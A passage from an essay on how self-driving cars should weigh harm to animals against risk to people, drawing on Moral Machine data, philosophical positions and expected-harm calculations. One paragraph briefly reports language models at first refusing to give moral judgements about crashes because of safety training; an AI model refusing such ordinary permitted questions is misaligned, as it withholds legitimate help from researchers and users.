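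Other simulator studies suggest that people choose badly under time pressure. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including one in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. More than a third of those who could have steered into an empty lane hit five pedestrians instead. Sütfeld and colleagues argue that a car's software could do better, since most real emergencies leave less than a second to react. That is a good reason to decide the car's response in advance, but it doesn't establish what the response should be.

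### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website on which visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017. In each dilemma, the car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters including a dog and a cat.

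A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Two are choices between people and pets, ten are choices between groups that differ in age, gender, fitness, social status or number, and one is completely random. The website also randomly varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers could therefore average over these details to isolate the effect of species.

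The researchers measured each preference as a difference in probability. For age, the difference was 0.49, meaning that users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger group than the older one. Since the two probabilities add up to 100%, users spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The preference for humans over pets was the strongest of the nine in the study, according to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. The original article shows its size only as a bar on a chart, but it exceeded the preference for the young, so users must have spared the humans more than about 75% of the time.

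Users therefore spared the pets in up to a quarter of these dilemmas. Some may have been responding to other details, such as people crossing against a red light, and others may have misread the small pictures. Awad and colleagues found that every character attribute had a larger effect among users who opened a written description, so the main results may understate how strongly people favour humans.

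The dilemmas about species always had as many pets as people, so they can't show how many dogs people would sacrifice for one human. In the random dilemmas with a single character on one side, users spared a cat 16 percentage points less often than an adult, and a dog slightly more often than a human criminal. The gap for the cat is fairly small, probably because the lone character often faced a larger group, and users spared the group whatever the character was.

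#### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries, each with at least 100 respondents, into three clusters by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, and the Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It also favoured humans over pets, but much less strongly than the other two clusters did.

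Individual differences mattered less. Among the 492,921 users who answered questions about themselves, more religious people were very slightly more inclined to spare humans. The researchers grouped users by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and every group favoured humans over pets on average.

### Children and adults

Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, tested whether people learn to put humans before animals as they grow up. They asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9, and 222 adults, which of two sinking boats to save. One boat held 1, 2, 10 or 100 people, and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. Participants could also say they couldn't decide.

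Almost all the adults saved one person rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs, but 71% of the children saved the 100 dogs. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less, although most still saved ten pigs over one person. The researchers also included choices between a person and ten plates or ten worms, to check that the children were not just picking the larger number.

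Children might like dogs and still believe that saving the person is right. To test this, the researchers asked 64 adults and 61 other children what a character who always does the right thing would do. The children again favoured humans less than the adults did.

Adults might favour people for their intelligence, which children might not care about. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated species from intelligence with a story in which magical snow had made some humans and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all could feel pain and emotion equally. Participants in the United States and Spain chose whom to save from sinking boats. Children favoured the human less than adults did, even when the human and the monkey were equally clever. In the American sample, adults also favoured the cleverer of two humans or two monkeys, while children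 showed no clear preference.

These studies suggest that adults give some weight to species itself. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* also reports that people gave humans greater protection even when the animals had higher mental abilities. Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn from their society that humans matter far more. The view could still be right, since people also learn from others that slavery is wrong. But its being learned would weaken any argument that putting humans first must be right because everyone finds it obvious.

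The species and the numbers matter much more to the children than to the adults. The results of a survey about self-driving cars therefore depend partly on which animal it uses and whom it samples. People are probably more willing to spare a dog than most other animals because many people keep dogs, so results for dogs may not apply to deer or pigeons.

### What language models choose

Researchers have also put these dilemmas to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models agree more closely with human preferences in the Moral Machine. The disagreement follows a power law, so each doubling of a model's size reduces it by roughly the same proportion. A model can still match human preferences closely overall while differing on one factor, such as species.

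The wording of the task affects what such a test measures. *SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well language models can imitate human behaviour, tells the model to answer as a user of the Moral Machine website and can specify the user's country. Doing well on this test means predicting people's choices, which is different from judging for itself what a car should do. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) asked models for moral judgements about crashes, and they often refused to answer at first because of their safety training. The paper notes that this training may also influence the answers models do give.

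Agreement between a language model and the public is weak evidence that the public is right. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including much discussion of the Moral Machine, so they are likely to repeat common opinions along with the errors in them.

### What a forced choice leaves out

Neither the simulator nor the Moral Machine offered braking as an option, though a real car would usually try it first. People seem to want the car to brake when researchers allow it. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey of dilemmas with uncertain outcomes, in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, even if another action would produce a better result. Davnall and Lawlor recommend something similar for other reasons.

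The two-button format can also make people appear to have preferences they don't have. A Moral Machine user who thinks the car should ignore age can't say so and must still choose whether the older or the younger group dies. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue from studies with a revised format that this is why people appeared to want cars to treat human lives unequally. Their criticism is about choices between people. It probably applies less to choices between a person and a pet, because most adults in the sinking-boat study saved the person even though they could have declined to choose.

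A more serious problem for car designers is that every outcome in these experiments was certain. Suppose one person thinks a human life is worth 10 dogs and another thinks it is worth 1,000. Both would save a human rather than a dog when both outcomes are certain. But suppose a car must either kill a dog for certain or take a 1% risk of killing a motorcyclist. If both people multiply each harm by its probability, the first would treat the risk as equal to 0.1 dog deaths and accept it to save the dog. The second would treat it as equal to 10 dog deaths and hit the dog.

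The simulator and the Moral Machine's species dilemmas can't distinguish between these two people. The sinking-boat study narrows the range, because an adult who saves one person over 100 dogs must, by this way of counting, value a human life at more than 100 dogs. That adult would hit the dog to avoid a 1% risk to the motorcyclist, but might brake for the dog if the risk were one in a thousand. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that value-of-life models could include such probabilities. Researchers would need new data in which the probabilities vary, and people might not simply multiply the value of a life by the risk to it.

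Real software must also identify what it has detected. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their dilemmas made the technologically unrealistic assumptions of perfect recognition of every character and perfect prediction of who would die. If software assigns an 80% probability to a shape being a dog, its choice must allow for a 20% chance that the shape is something else, which users looking at a drawing of a dog did not have to consider.

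How researchers present a dilemma seems to matter less in traffic cases than in the footbridge case described earlier. In two traffic experiments, *How does the method change what we measure?* found only small differences between virtual reality and written questions. The preference for people over animals therefore probably doesn't come only from the use of cartoons or headsets.

Neither experiment had a representative sample. Most of Sütfeld and colleagues' participants were students or visitors to a philosophy conference, and nearly three quarters were men. About 70% of the Moral Machine users who gave their gender were men, and most were in their 20s or 30s and had been to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population by age, gender, income and education, the strongest preferences hardly changed. This correction helps only if, for example, the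 older women who visited the website make similar choices to older women who did not.

### From preferences to policy

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer. Sütfeld and colleagues argue that moral judgements depend on context, so designers should base a car's decisions on what people choose in similar traffic situations. But the fact that people's judgements vary with the situation does not show that a car should copy them. The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected to their approach in a commentary (2017). In *Response* (2018), Sütfeld and colleagues described their experiment more modestly, as a test of a method and a contribution to the debate.

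Users of the Moral Machine tended to spare humans over animals and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues point out that the first preference agrees with rule 7 of the German code, while the second conflicts with rule 9, which forbids distinctions by age. Users also tended to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. If popularity were enough to justify rule 7, it would also count against rule 9 and in favour of cars that protect the rich. Anyone who accepts the preference for humans but rejects the others needs a reason besides the survey.

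Differences between countries raise the question of whether cars should follow local opinion. *The Relativistic Car* contrasts relativists, who think that what is right depends on a society's dominant moral beliefs, with universalists, who think it does not. A relativist might accept a car that takes slightly more risk to spare a dog in Brazil than in Japan. If only local opinion differs between the two countries, a universalist would say that at least one of the settings is wrong.

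Awad and colleagues' main argument for considering public opinion is practical, and they do not claim that the public should decide. If people reject the way self-driving cars behave, they may refuse to buy them or share the road with them, and any lives the cars could have saved would be lost. This is a good reason to find out what people think and to explain any rule that departs from their views. Public opinion matters more for self-driving cars than for many other products, because pedestrians are exposed to the cars without having chosen to use them.

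Survey answers are an imperfect guide to what people will accept. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that would protect the occupants. People may also judge a car more harshly than a human driver for the same action, as *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found in two experiments. People could therefore approve of a rule in a survey and still be angry when a car follows it.

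Putting people before animals is popular, so rule 7 itself should cause little opposition. The death of the cat KitKat in San Francisco attracted wide attention, but sparing it would have put nobody in danger. People can rank humans far above cats and still expect a car to wait for a cat to move. The Moral Machine did not measure that expectation, because in every dilemma about pets, sparing them meant killing somebody.

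Some researchers now study more ordinary driving. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed ethicists and members of the public traffic scenes in which nobody's life was at stake. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether a collision followed. The driver's character had the most consistent effect on people's judgements, and the ethicists largely agreed with one another despite holding different moral theories. A similar study could vary how hard a car brakes for a dog and how closely a motorcyclist follows, then ask people which responses they would accept.

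## Should harm to a person always outrank harm to an animal?

Harm to a person should usually outrank harm to an animal, but the case for always ranking it higher is weak. Philosophers would usually save a person rather than a dog if only one could live, whether they start from human dignity, a hierarchy of species, equal consideration of interests or animal rights. They disagree when the person faces only a small risk or a minor injury, or when many animals would die. A car that put every tiny risk to people first would hardly ever brake for an animal, so anyone who defends an absolute ranking has to decide which risks the car may ignore.

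### Human dignity and strict priority

Under strict priority, any harm or risk of harm to a person outweighs any amount of harm to animals. This view usually rests on human dignity. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that everything has either a price or a dignity. People can replace a thing that has a price with something of equal value, but nothing is equivalent to a being with dignity. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how many dogs are worth one person. Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and rule 7 of the German code, which puts people before animals, fits that tradition.

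If every human being has dignity, strict priority for people protects them all equally, however old, ill or disabled they are. It also matches what road users can reasonably expect of each other. A motorcyclist who takes care not to endanger others can expect them not to injure a person to spare a dog. Engineers can also program this ranking without estimating what an animal's life is worth.

Kant attributed dignity to people because they can reason and govern themselves by moral principles, but babies and some people with severe brain damage can't. Critics ask why, if these people still have full dignity, animals with similar mental abilities don't. Philosophers call this the argument from species overlap, and Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, report that opponents have found it difficult to undermine. Defenders of dignity can answer that it belongs to every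 member of a species whose members normally reason. This protects all humans, but it makes group membership matter more than an individual's own abilities, which also needs defending.

The appeal to dignity also does not fully justify strict priority. It gives a reason never to trade a person's life for something else, but not a reason to let a dog die to save someone from a bruise. Kant could accept the dog's death more easily than most people today, since he thought cruelty to animals was wrong only because it made people more likely to be cruel to one another. According to Coghlan and Parker, most philosophers and scientists now think that animals matter for their own sake. Anyone who agrees needs another argument for giving an animal's life no weight against even the slightest human injury.

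### Kagan's hierarchy

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that animals count morally, but for less than people. His premises are that the features that give a being moral standing are more developed in some beings than in others, and that beings with more of these features should count for more unless there is some special explanation to the contrary. He concludes that people have a higher moral status than animals, and that some animals have a higher status than others.

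Kagan suggests, purely as an illustration, that there might be five levels below people:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Closest to people | Dolphins, whales, squid, great apes |
| Highly intelligent | Dogs, pigs, parrots |
| Middle | Rabbits, cows, squirrels |
| Lower | Other birds, fish, reptiles |
| Lowest | Insects, spiders |

Kagan proposes only a few levels because he thinks moral rules should suit the limited abilities of the people who follow them. With ten or twenty levels, people would often put an animal in the wrong one. For the same reason, people should normally go by an animal's species instead of assessing each animal's mental abilities. Both points apply to a car, which has a fraction of a second to classify what is in front of it. A short list would also resemble how people seem to choose, since five broad categories were enough to predict most decisions in the Osnabrück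 driving simulator.

If status in the hierarchy depends on mental abilities, people with severe cognitive impairments may have a lower status than other people. Kagan accepts this uncomfortable consequence but softens it by arguing that someone's status may be higher because they could have been a person in the full sense. A car's designers could avoid the problem by putting all humans in one category. In Germany they would have to, since rule 9 of the German code forbids distinctions by mental constitution.

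Kagan also considers a version with only two levels. In it, people have rights that nobody may override merely to produce better results, while animals have no such rights and we need only minimise the total harm to them. Kagan doubts that a good theory would be this crude, but this version resembles the German code, which forbids setting human victims off against one another and allows a car to sacrifice an animal.

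Kagan calls the present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", and he does not intend the hierarchy as an excuse for ignoring them. Even if animals count for less than people, they can still count for far more than most people acknowledge.

*All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others? (2020)*, a review of Kagan's book on the subject, rejects the premise that moral standing ultimately rests on agency (the capacity to act on one's own preferences) and Kagan's claim that giving animals equal status would demand too much of people.

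One of Kagan's main arguments against giving animals equal moral status concerns fairness. Many people think that help should go first to whoever is worst off. A mouse's life contains far less of what makes life good than a person's does, so if mice had equal status, people might owe them enormous amounts of help. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, replies that a modified form of this reasoning counts equally against Kagan's own view, and that people who believe in equal status can use any answer Kagan could give.

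### Equal consideration of interests

Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, is the best-known defender of the equal status that Kagan rejects. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1989) extends the reasoning of the campaigns for racial and sexual equality to animals. He argues for equal consideration of interests, which means that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. If a cut hurts a dog as much as a similar cut hurts a person, the two pains matter equally. Singer uses the term speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism, for giving the dog's pain less weight merely because the dog isn't human.

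Equal consideration of interests doesn't make all lives equally valuable. A dog and a person may have the same interest in avoiding a broken leg but different interests in staying alive. A person usually has relationships and long-term plans that death would cut short. People also live longer. Someone who dies at 30 might lose 50 years, while a dog that dies at 5 might lose 8. Equal consideration therefore normally favours saving the person.

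How much more a person loses by dying than an animal does depends on what makes a life go well. Coghlan and Parker describe three common theories. On the first, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, so a dog that enjoys every day could lose a good deal by dying. On the second, what matters is whether a being gets what it wants. Some philosophers therefore deny that death harms animals at all, because they think animals have no desires about the distant future. The third also counts things such as health, play and company, whether or not the animal wants them. Someone can accept Singer's principle and still be very unsure how a dog's death compares with a person's.

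The same reasoning could favour a young dog over a very old person with only months to live. Few people would accept that conclusion, and a car could not act on it without discriminating by age. Designers who accept equal consideration would therefore have to base their calculations on an average human life, as governments do when they value road safety.

### Regan's lifeboat

The American philosopher Tom Regan objected to adding up interests in this way. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that every "subject of a life" has equal inherent value and a right not to be treated merely as a means of benefiting others. A subject of a life has beliefs, desires, memories, some sense of the future and a welfare of its own. Regan thought normal mammals at least a year old clearly qualify, including adult dogs and deer.

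Surprisingly, Regan would also sacrifice a dog to save a person. He imagined four adults and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them. They all weigh about the same, and unless one goes overboard, all five will die. Regan concluded that the dog should go overboard. He held that the dog has the same inherent value as the people, but that death would harm it less because it would lose fewer opportunities for satisfaction.

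Regan went further and said that a million dogs should go overboard if that was the only way to save the four people. He argued that a million smaller losses do not add up to one larger loss, because nobody suffers the total. He therefore gave priority to whoever would be worst off. He did count numbers when the individual harms were comparable, so he would save fifty people rather than one.

The lifeboat example is an imperfect guide to driving because the dog in the boat will drown even if nobody touches it, whereas a dog on the road is in danger only because a car is coming. Regan also argued, about safety tests on animals, that people who take a risk for their own benefit may not pass it on to others who have not chosen it. A passenger who chooses to travel through a forest at 80 km/h imposes a risk on deer that have not chosen it. Regan's theory therefore gives stronger reasons for a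 car to slow down before it meets an animal than the lifeboat example suggests.

### Numbers and minor injuries

Under all four positions, the car should save one person over one dog when only one of them can live. The table shows what each position implies when the number of dogs or the severity of the person's injury changes, assuming every outcome is certain.

| Position | One person or one dog | One person or a million dogs | A person's sprained wrist or a dog's life |
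|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Spare the person | Spare the person | Spare the person |
| Weighted ranking | Spare the person | Spare the dogs | Spare the dog |
| Equal consideration | Spare the person | Spare the dogs | Spare the dog |
| Regan's animal rights | Spare the person | Spare the person | Spare the dog |

The entries for the weighted ranking assume that a dog's death matters more than a sprained wrist and at least a millionth as much as a person's death. Someone who gave dogs almost no weight would reach the same answers as a defender of strict priority. The third-column entry for equal consideration assumes that dying is bad for a dog, which not every theory of wellbeing accepts.

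A self-driving car's designers choose one setting for a whole fleet, which may encounter millions of animals over its lifetime. Whether many small harms can add up therefore matters for that choice, even if each car meets one animal at a time.

### A 5% risk to a person

Most real conflicts between people and animals also involve probabilities. Sütfeld and colleagues ask whether a car should accept a 5% chance of hurting someone to save a dog that would otherwise almost certainly die. They offer the question as a reason to give each species a value, but do not answer it.

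Under strict priority, the car hits the dog. Under a weighted ranking, the answer depends on how bad the injury would be and how much a dog's death counts. Let the death of a person count as 1. Then let D be the weight of a dog's death, s the severity of the person's injury, p the probability of that injury if the car spares the dog, and q the probability that the dog dies if the car does not. Multiplying each harm by its probability, the car should spare the dog if qD is greater than ps. The answer flips when the two are equal:

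D = ps/q

This example assumes that p is 0.05, q is 0.95, a serious injury counts as one eighth of a death, and a minor injury counts as one hundredth of a death. The last two columns use different sets of weights, but both assume that a dog loses a tenth as much as a person by dying. Equal consideration makes no further reduction, so D is 0.1. The weighted ranking multiplies that tenth by a moral status of 0.3 for the dog, compared with 1 for a person, so D is 0.03.

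| Injury the person risks | D at which the answer flips | Equal consideration, D = 0.1 | Weighted ranking, D = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.053 (1 person = 19 dogs) | Spare the dog | Hit the dog |
| Serious injury | 0.0066 (1 person = 152 dogs) | Spare the dog | Spare the dog |
| Minor injury | 0.00053 (1 person = 1,900 dogs) | Spare the dog | Spare the dog |

When the person risks death, the car should spare the dog only if a person's death counts for less than the deaths of 19 dogs, but when the person risks a serious injury, it should spare the dog even if a person's death counts for as much as the deaths of 150 dogs. The severity of the injury can therefore matter more than the dog's exact moral status. One of Kagan's illustrative scales of moral status runs from 1 for people down to 0.1 for the lowest beings. If a dog loses a tenth as much by dying as a person does, a car that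 risks seriously injuring the person should spare any dog with a status above 0.066, which covers every level on that scale.

Allegri (2021) argues in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* that the dispute between hierarchy and equal status matters less in practice than it appears to. Our comparison partly supports this, because the two sets of weights give the same answer in two of the three rows, but the dispute still matters when a person could die.

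Many adults would reject both sets of weights. If adults in the sinking-boat study were multiplying numbers in this way, their choices imply a D below 0.01, so they should hit the dog to avoid a 5% risk of death. They might still brake for the dog if the person risked only a minor injury.

Regan's principles compare how badly each individual would suffer but have no formula for risk. A follower of Regan could argue that a dog facing almost certain death is worse off than a person with a 5% chance of a broken arm. If the person might die, the follower would need an extra rule about risk to decide whom to protect.

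The calculation also leaves out who creates the danger and who bears it. A 5% risk to a passenger who asked the car to hurry differs from the same risk to a cyclist in the next lane. Lawlor's rule would forbid swerving towards the cyclist, whatever the result of the calculation, but would allow braking in the car's own lane.

#### When the dog might be a child

Even a car that follows strict priority may have to brake for what looks like a dog. Suppose the software assigns a 99% probability that a shape is a dog and a 1% probability that it is a crouching child. If the car does not brake, it will hit and almost certainly kill the dog or child. Braking carries a 5% risk of seriously injuring a motorcyclist. Using the same figures as above, the expected harm to people is 0.0095 if the car carries on and 0.00625 if it brakes, so it should brake.

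The answer changes when the chance that the shape is a child is about 0.66%. Under strict priority, a car with imperfect sensors would therefore often brake for dogs, but only because they might be children. A software update that made a fleet better at telling dogs from children could then lead it to kill more dogs, unless its designers had also given harm to dogs some weight of its own.

### Ignoring very small risks

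Almost any braking puts somebody at slight risk. A passenger may have taken off a seat belt, or a cyclist may be closer behind than the sensors indicate. Strict priority for people lets harm to animals decide the matter only when the available actions are exactly equally safe for people, which almost never happens. It would have a car drive through a family of ducks on an empty road to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting its passenger. The car would still brake for a moose, because hitting one endangers people, but an animal's capacity to suffer would almost never affect what the car did.

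Few defenders of human dignity want this result. They can avoid it by setting a threshold for risk to people. The car ignores any risk below the threshold and spares the animal if it can, but it always protects people first when the risk is above the threshold.

The best argument for a threshold is that people already impose small risks on one another for trivial reasons, and few people think this violates anyone's dignity. According to the crash data described earlier, average human drivers in the places where Waymo operates would have about one crash with a serious injury or death every 4.7 million miles. A five-mile drive to collect a pizza carries about a one in a million chance of such a crash. If that risk is acceptable for collecting a pizza, it should be acceptable for saving a dog's life. A threshold is also more practical, because software can't distinguish a risk of one in ten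 million from one in a hundred million in the half second before it acts, and a rule that depended on the difference would make the car respond to noise in the estimates.

A threshold has a drawback too, because a slight change in risk can abruptly change how the car treats animals. Suppose the threshold is a one in a million chance of serious injury to a person. The car would brake for a squirrel if the risk were slightly below that, but run over ten dogs if it were slightly above. A weighted ranking has no such jump, because a slightly higher risk only slightly strengthens the case against braking.

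Designers could reduce the jump by having the car brake as hard as it can without exceeding the threshold. Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h reacts in half a second to a dog 15 m ahead. Full braking would stop it in time, but a vehicle close behind makes that too dangerous, so the car can brake at only 3 m/s². It would reach the dog's position at about 29 km/h, slightly later than if it had not braked. A dog running at 8 m/s would get about a metre farther in that extra time, which might be enough to clear the car's path.

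Small risks also add up. If a large fleet braked for animals ten million times a year, with a one in a million chance of seriously injuring someone each time, the braking would seriously injure about ten people a year. A defender of strict priority might accept each decision but not the total. The short delays in the dispute over Wales's 20 mph limit added up in the same way.

One solution is to limit the total risk instead of each individual risk. A regulator could cap the number of injuries a fleet is expected to cause each year by braking for animals, much as Krook and colleagues limit how often a car may hit pedestrians. Strict priority would set the cap, but the company would need a weighted ranking of animals such as dogs, deer and pigeons to decide which to brake for within it.

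### Whether better cars create new duties

People have hit animals for as long as they have driven, and few drivers regard it as a serious wrong. Singer and Tse, in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, cite an estimate that vehicles kill between 89 million and 340 million birds on American roads each year. Together with Tse Yip Fai, a researcher on AI and animals, Singer has argued that self-driving cars change what people owe to these animals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

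1. Killing and injuring animals on roads was always a moral problem. Drivers ignored it because they did not care, or because they assumed that the benefits of driving outweighed the harm.
2. Human drivers have a partial excuse, since they often can't react quickly enough. It is only partial, because they could drive more slowly or avoid travelling at dusk and at night.
3. A self-driving car may be able to detect an animal sooner and respond faster, so its designers can't rely on the same excuse.
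4. If a company can greatly reduce the suffering of animals at little cost to people, it is wrong not to do so.

Singer and Tse also argue for acting early, because if the public comes to accept that self-driving cars may hit animals as freely as human drivers do, that expectation will be harder to change once the cars are widespread.

Anyone who thinks that animals matter to some degree can accept the argument, even if they reject equal consideration. This includes defenders of strict priority, when no person is at risk. The argument depends much more on whether the burden on people is small, and that burden varies widely. Waiting a few seconds for a cat to come out from under a parked car is almost no burden. Slowing enough beside every forest to stop for a leaping deer would add more than half an hour to the hour-long journey described earlier. The argument clearly supports a duty to wait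 for the cat, but for the deer it supports only much smaller reductions in speed than that.

Which animals count also matters. On Christmas Island, tens of millions of crabs cross the roads during their annual migration, and a short drive could kill hundreds of them. Crabs can probably feel pain, though this is less certain than it is for mammals. If they can, the only way to avoid great harm may be not to drive there at all, and the island's authorities do close some roads. But hardly anyone would buy a car that wouldn't drive near insects. A manufacturer with a standard this strict would lose customers to less careful rivals, and animals might end up worse off.

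Singer and Tse therefore propose starting with mid-sized vertebrates and adding small ones later. They expect a backlash if companies try to include invertebrates, because those are much harder to detect and people care about them less. They also doubt that companies will do even this much without pressure. Hitting dogs and cats hurts a company's reputation, and hitting a large animal can injure passengers and damage the car, but companies have no such reasons to avoid pigeons.

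### Harm by design and harm by neglect

Coghlan and Parker include such harms in a framework that sorts the ways AI can harm animals into five kinds. They adapted it from the work of the animal welfare scientist David Fraser. The table applies the framework to cars, and the examples in the first, fourth and fifth rows go beyond those Coghlan and Parker give.

| Kind of harm | How it could arise with self-driving cars |
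|---|---|
| Intentional, and illegal or widely condemned | Someone alters a car's software so that it runs over animals |
| Intentional, but legal or widely accepted | Designers have a car ignore small animals to save time |
| Unintentional and direct | Designers never consider how some animals look or move |
| Unintentional and indirect | Cheap travel leads to more roads through animals' habitats |
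| Foregone benefit | A company could add better animal detection but does not |

Two identical collisions can therefore count as different kinds of harm. If a car hits a rabbit because its designers decided that braking for rabbits was not worth the delay, the harm is an accepted result of their choice. If nobody thought about rabbits, the harm is a result of neglect. Coghlan and Parker mention an example of neglect. When Volvo tested its self-driving technology in Australia, it discovered that the hopping of kangaroos confused the system, which engineers had trained in the northern hemisphere.

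The distinction between an oversight and a deliberate choice matters both for blame and for how to fix the problem. More testing can correct an oversight like Volvo's, but changing a deliberate decision to ignore small animals requires persuading the company or its regulator that the animals are worth the delay.

#### Speciesist bias in AI

Neglect can also come from an AI's training data. Coghlan and Parker describe work by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues, who argue that image recognition, language models and recommendation systems all show bias against animals. The software might label an animal as food or associate it with words such as "disgusting". For a car, missing data is the more direct danger. If the training images include thousands of dogs and hardly any foxes, the software may fail to recognise a fox even if its designers want the car to avoid it.

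Language models show a similar pattern. A December 2025 article in Nautilus reports the results of repeatedly asking models to list the world's ten most pressing ethical issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 included the treatment of animals in six of ten lists, but never in the top three. The models also readily gave recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs.

The charge of speciesism is stronger when software distinguishes between animals with similar abilities than when it distinguishes between animals and people. A model that puts human problems first may be consistent with Kagan's view. But treating dogs very differently from pigs is hard to defend even on that view, since his illustrative hierarchy puts both on the same level.

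#### Animals in ethical guidelines

Governments, companies and professional bodies have issued hundreds of guidelines on AI ethics, but these rarely mention animals. Singer and Tse reviewed 72 and found that only the Serbian government's discussed animals. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) mention some further exceptions, including the Montréal Declaration of 2017, which refers to the wellbeing of "all sentient beings", and the 2019 guidelines in which the European Commission asks developers to consider risks to animals.

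Coghlan and colleagues argue that such guidelines should include sentient animals. Of the objections they answer, the most relevant to cars is that duties to people almost always override duties to animals, so designers can ignore animals in practice. They call this attitude "relative dismissal", a term from the philosopher Mary Midgley. They reply that ignoring animals would make sense if an animal's moral value were tiny, like that of a jellyfish that feels nothing, but most people think injuring a dog requires a much better reason than convenience. Protecting animals also does not always conflict with people's interests.

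That reply is convincing for the many cases where a car could spare an animal by waiting or slowing a little, but it doesn't show what the car should do when a motorcyclist is close behind. Coghlan and colleagues do not claim that animals and people are moral equals, and they accept that general principles need careful interpretation in particular cases.

Another objection is that voluntary guidelines achieve little and let companies appear ethical while avoiding regulation. Coghlan and colleagues concede much of this, citing a study in which reading ethical guidance had no immediate effect on how engineers and students answered questions about technology. They would include animals anyway, mainly because people overlook them so easily, and they note that lawmakers often draw on earlier voluntary codes. A sentence about animals in a guideline is unlikely to change how a car brakes next year,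 but it might lead a company to record how many animals its cars hit.

### Pets and wild animals

Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the public might accept a system that favoured pets over game or birds. They may well be right, but public acceptance would not justify the preference.

Differences in mental ability only partly support ranking pets above other animals. On Kagan's illustrative levels, a dog ranks above a pigeon or a rabbit because of its mental abilities, not because somebody owns it. A pet rabbit has the same status as a wild one, and pet and wild parrots both rank level with dogs.

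Relationships provide another reason. Coghlan and colleagues argue that people may have more numerous and stricter duties to animals that depend on them, such as companion animals. Humans bred dogs to live with them, and a dog is on a city street because people brought it there. This clearly gives the owner special duties, but it is less clear that it gives any to a taxi company with no prior connection to the dog. The company may also have a kind of relationship with wild animals, because roads cut through their habitats and its cars endanger them.

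The owner's grief is a harm to a person, so it counts under all four positions. It could even be a problem for strict priority, because if any harm to a person outweighs any harm to animals, the car should kill any number of wild deer to spare one family the grief of losing a cat. A defender of strict priority could limit the ranking to bodily injury, as rule 7 does by referring to personal injury, but then the family's grief would no longer put a pet ahead of a wild animal.

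But grief can't be the main reason to spare an animal. If a car hit a family's dog and a stray with the same temperament and life expectancy, it would hurt them equally and take the same number of years from each. If only the owner's feelings mattered, hitting the stray would be no worse than hitting a cardboard box. Coghlan and colleagues similarly argue that mistreating an animal can wrong the animal itself, whereas smashing a computer may wrong its owner but not the computer.

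A wild animal's death may also harm other animals. Discussing traps for feral animals, Coghlan and Parker note that a death can distress the surviving members of a group. A doe killed in spring may have a fawn that will starve without her. The fawn's suffering is easier to overlook than an owner's grief because nobody will complain to the company about it, but that doesn't make it less serious.

An owner's grief could be a reasonable ground for sparing a pet rather than an otherwise similar stray. But a car will almost never face that choice, and its software could seldom tell the two apart. A preference for pets would matter far more when a company decides which animals its software should learn to recognise and how much delay it will accept for each. If the company considers only animals whose owners might complain, its cars may become very good at avoiding dogs and cats but keep hitting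 foxes, hedgehogs and birds in much larger numbers.

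## What do laws and manufacturers have a car do about an animal in its path?

Under most traffic laws, how a driver should respond to an animal in the road depends mainly on the danger to people. Some laws also require drivers to stop after hitting certain animals, usually livestock and dogs. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving gives human life the highest priority but does not mention animals. Waymo says it handles large animals by reducing the danger to people, and that braking for some small ones can be dangerous. A self-driving car could protect many animals without ranking them against people if it drove more slowly at night where animals often cross and checked underneath itself before moving off.

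### Animals killed and people hurt

Vehicles kill hundreds of millions of animals a year. In *Global Roadkill Data*, Grilo, Neves and colleagues (2025) cite estimates of 194 million birds and 29 million mammals in Europe, and 17 million birds and mammals in Latin America. For the United States, they cite up to 340 million birds, the top of the range that Singer and Tse use. About 335,000 hedgehogs die on British roads each year, according to *Temporal and spatial patterns of small vertebrate roadkill*.

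These totals are rough, because small carcasses may disappear before anyone counts them. Grilo and colleagues compiled 208,570 records of dead animals from 54 countries. Mammals make up 61% of the records and birds only 8%, although the European estimates imply that nearly seven birds die for every mammal, perhaps partly because a dead deer is easier to find than a dead sparrow.

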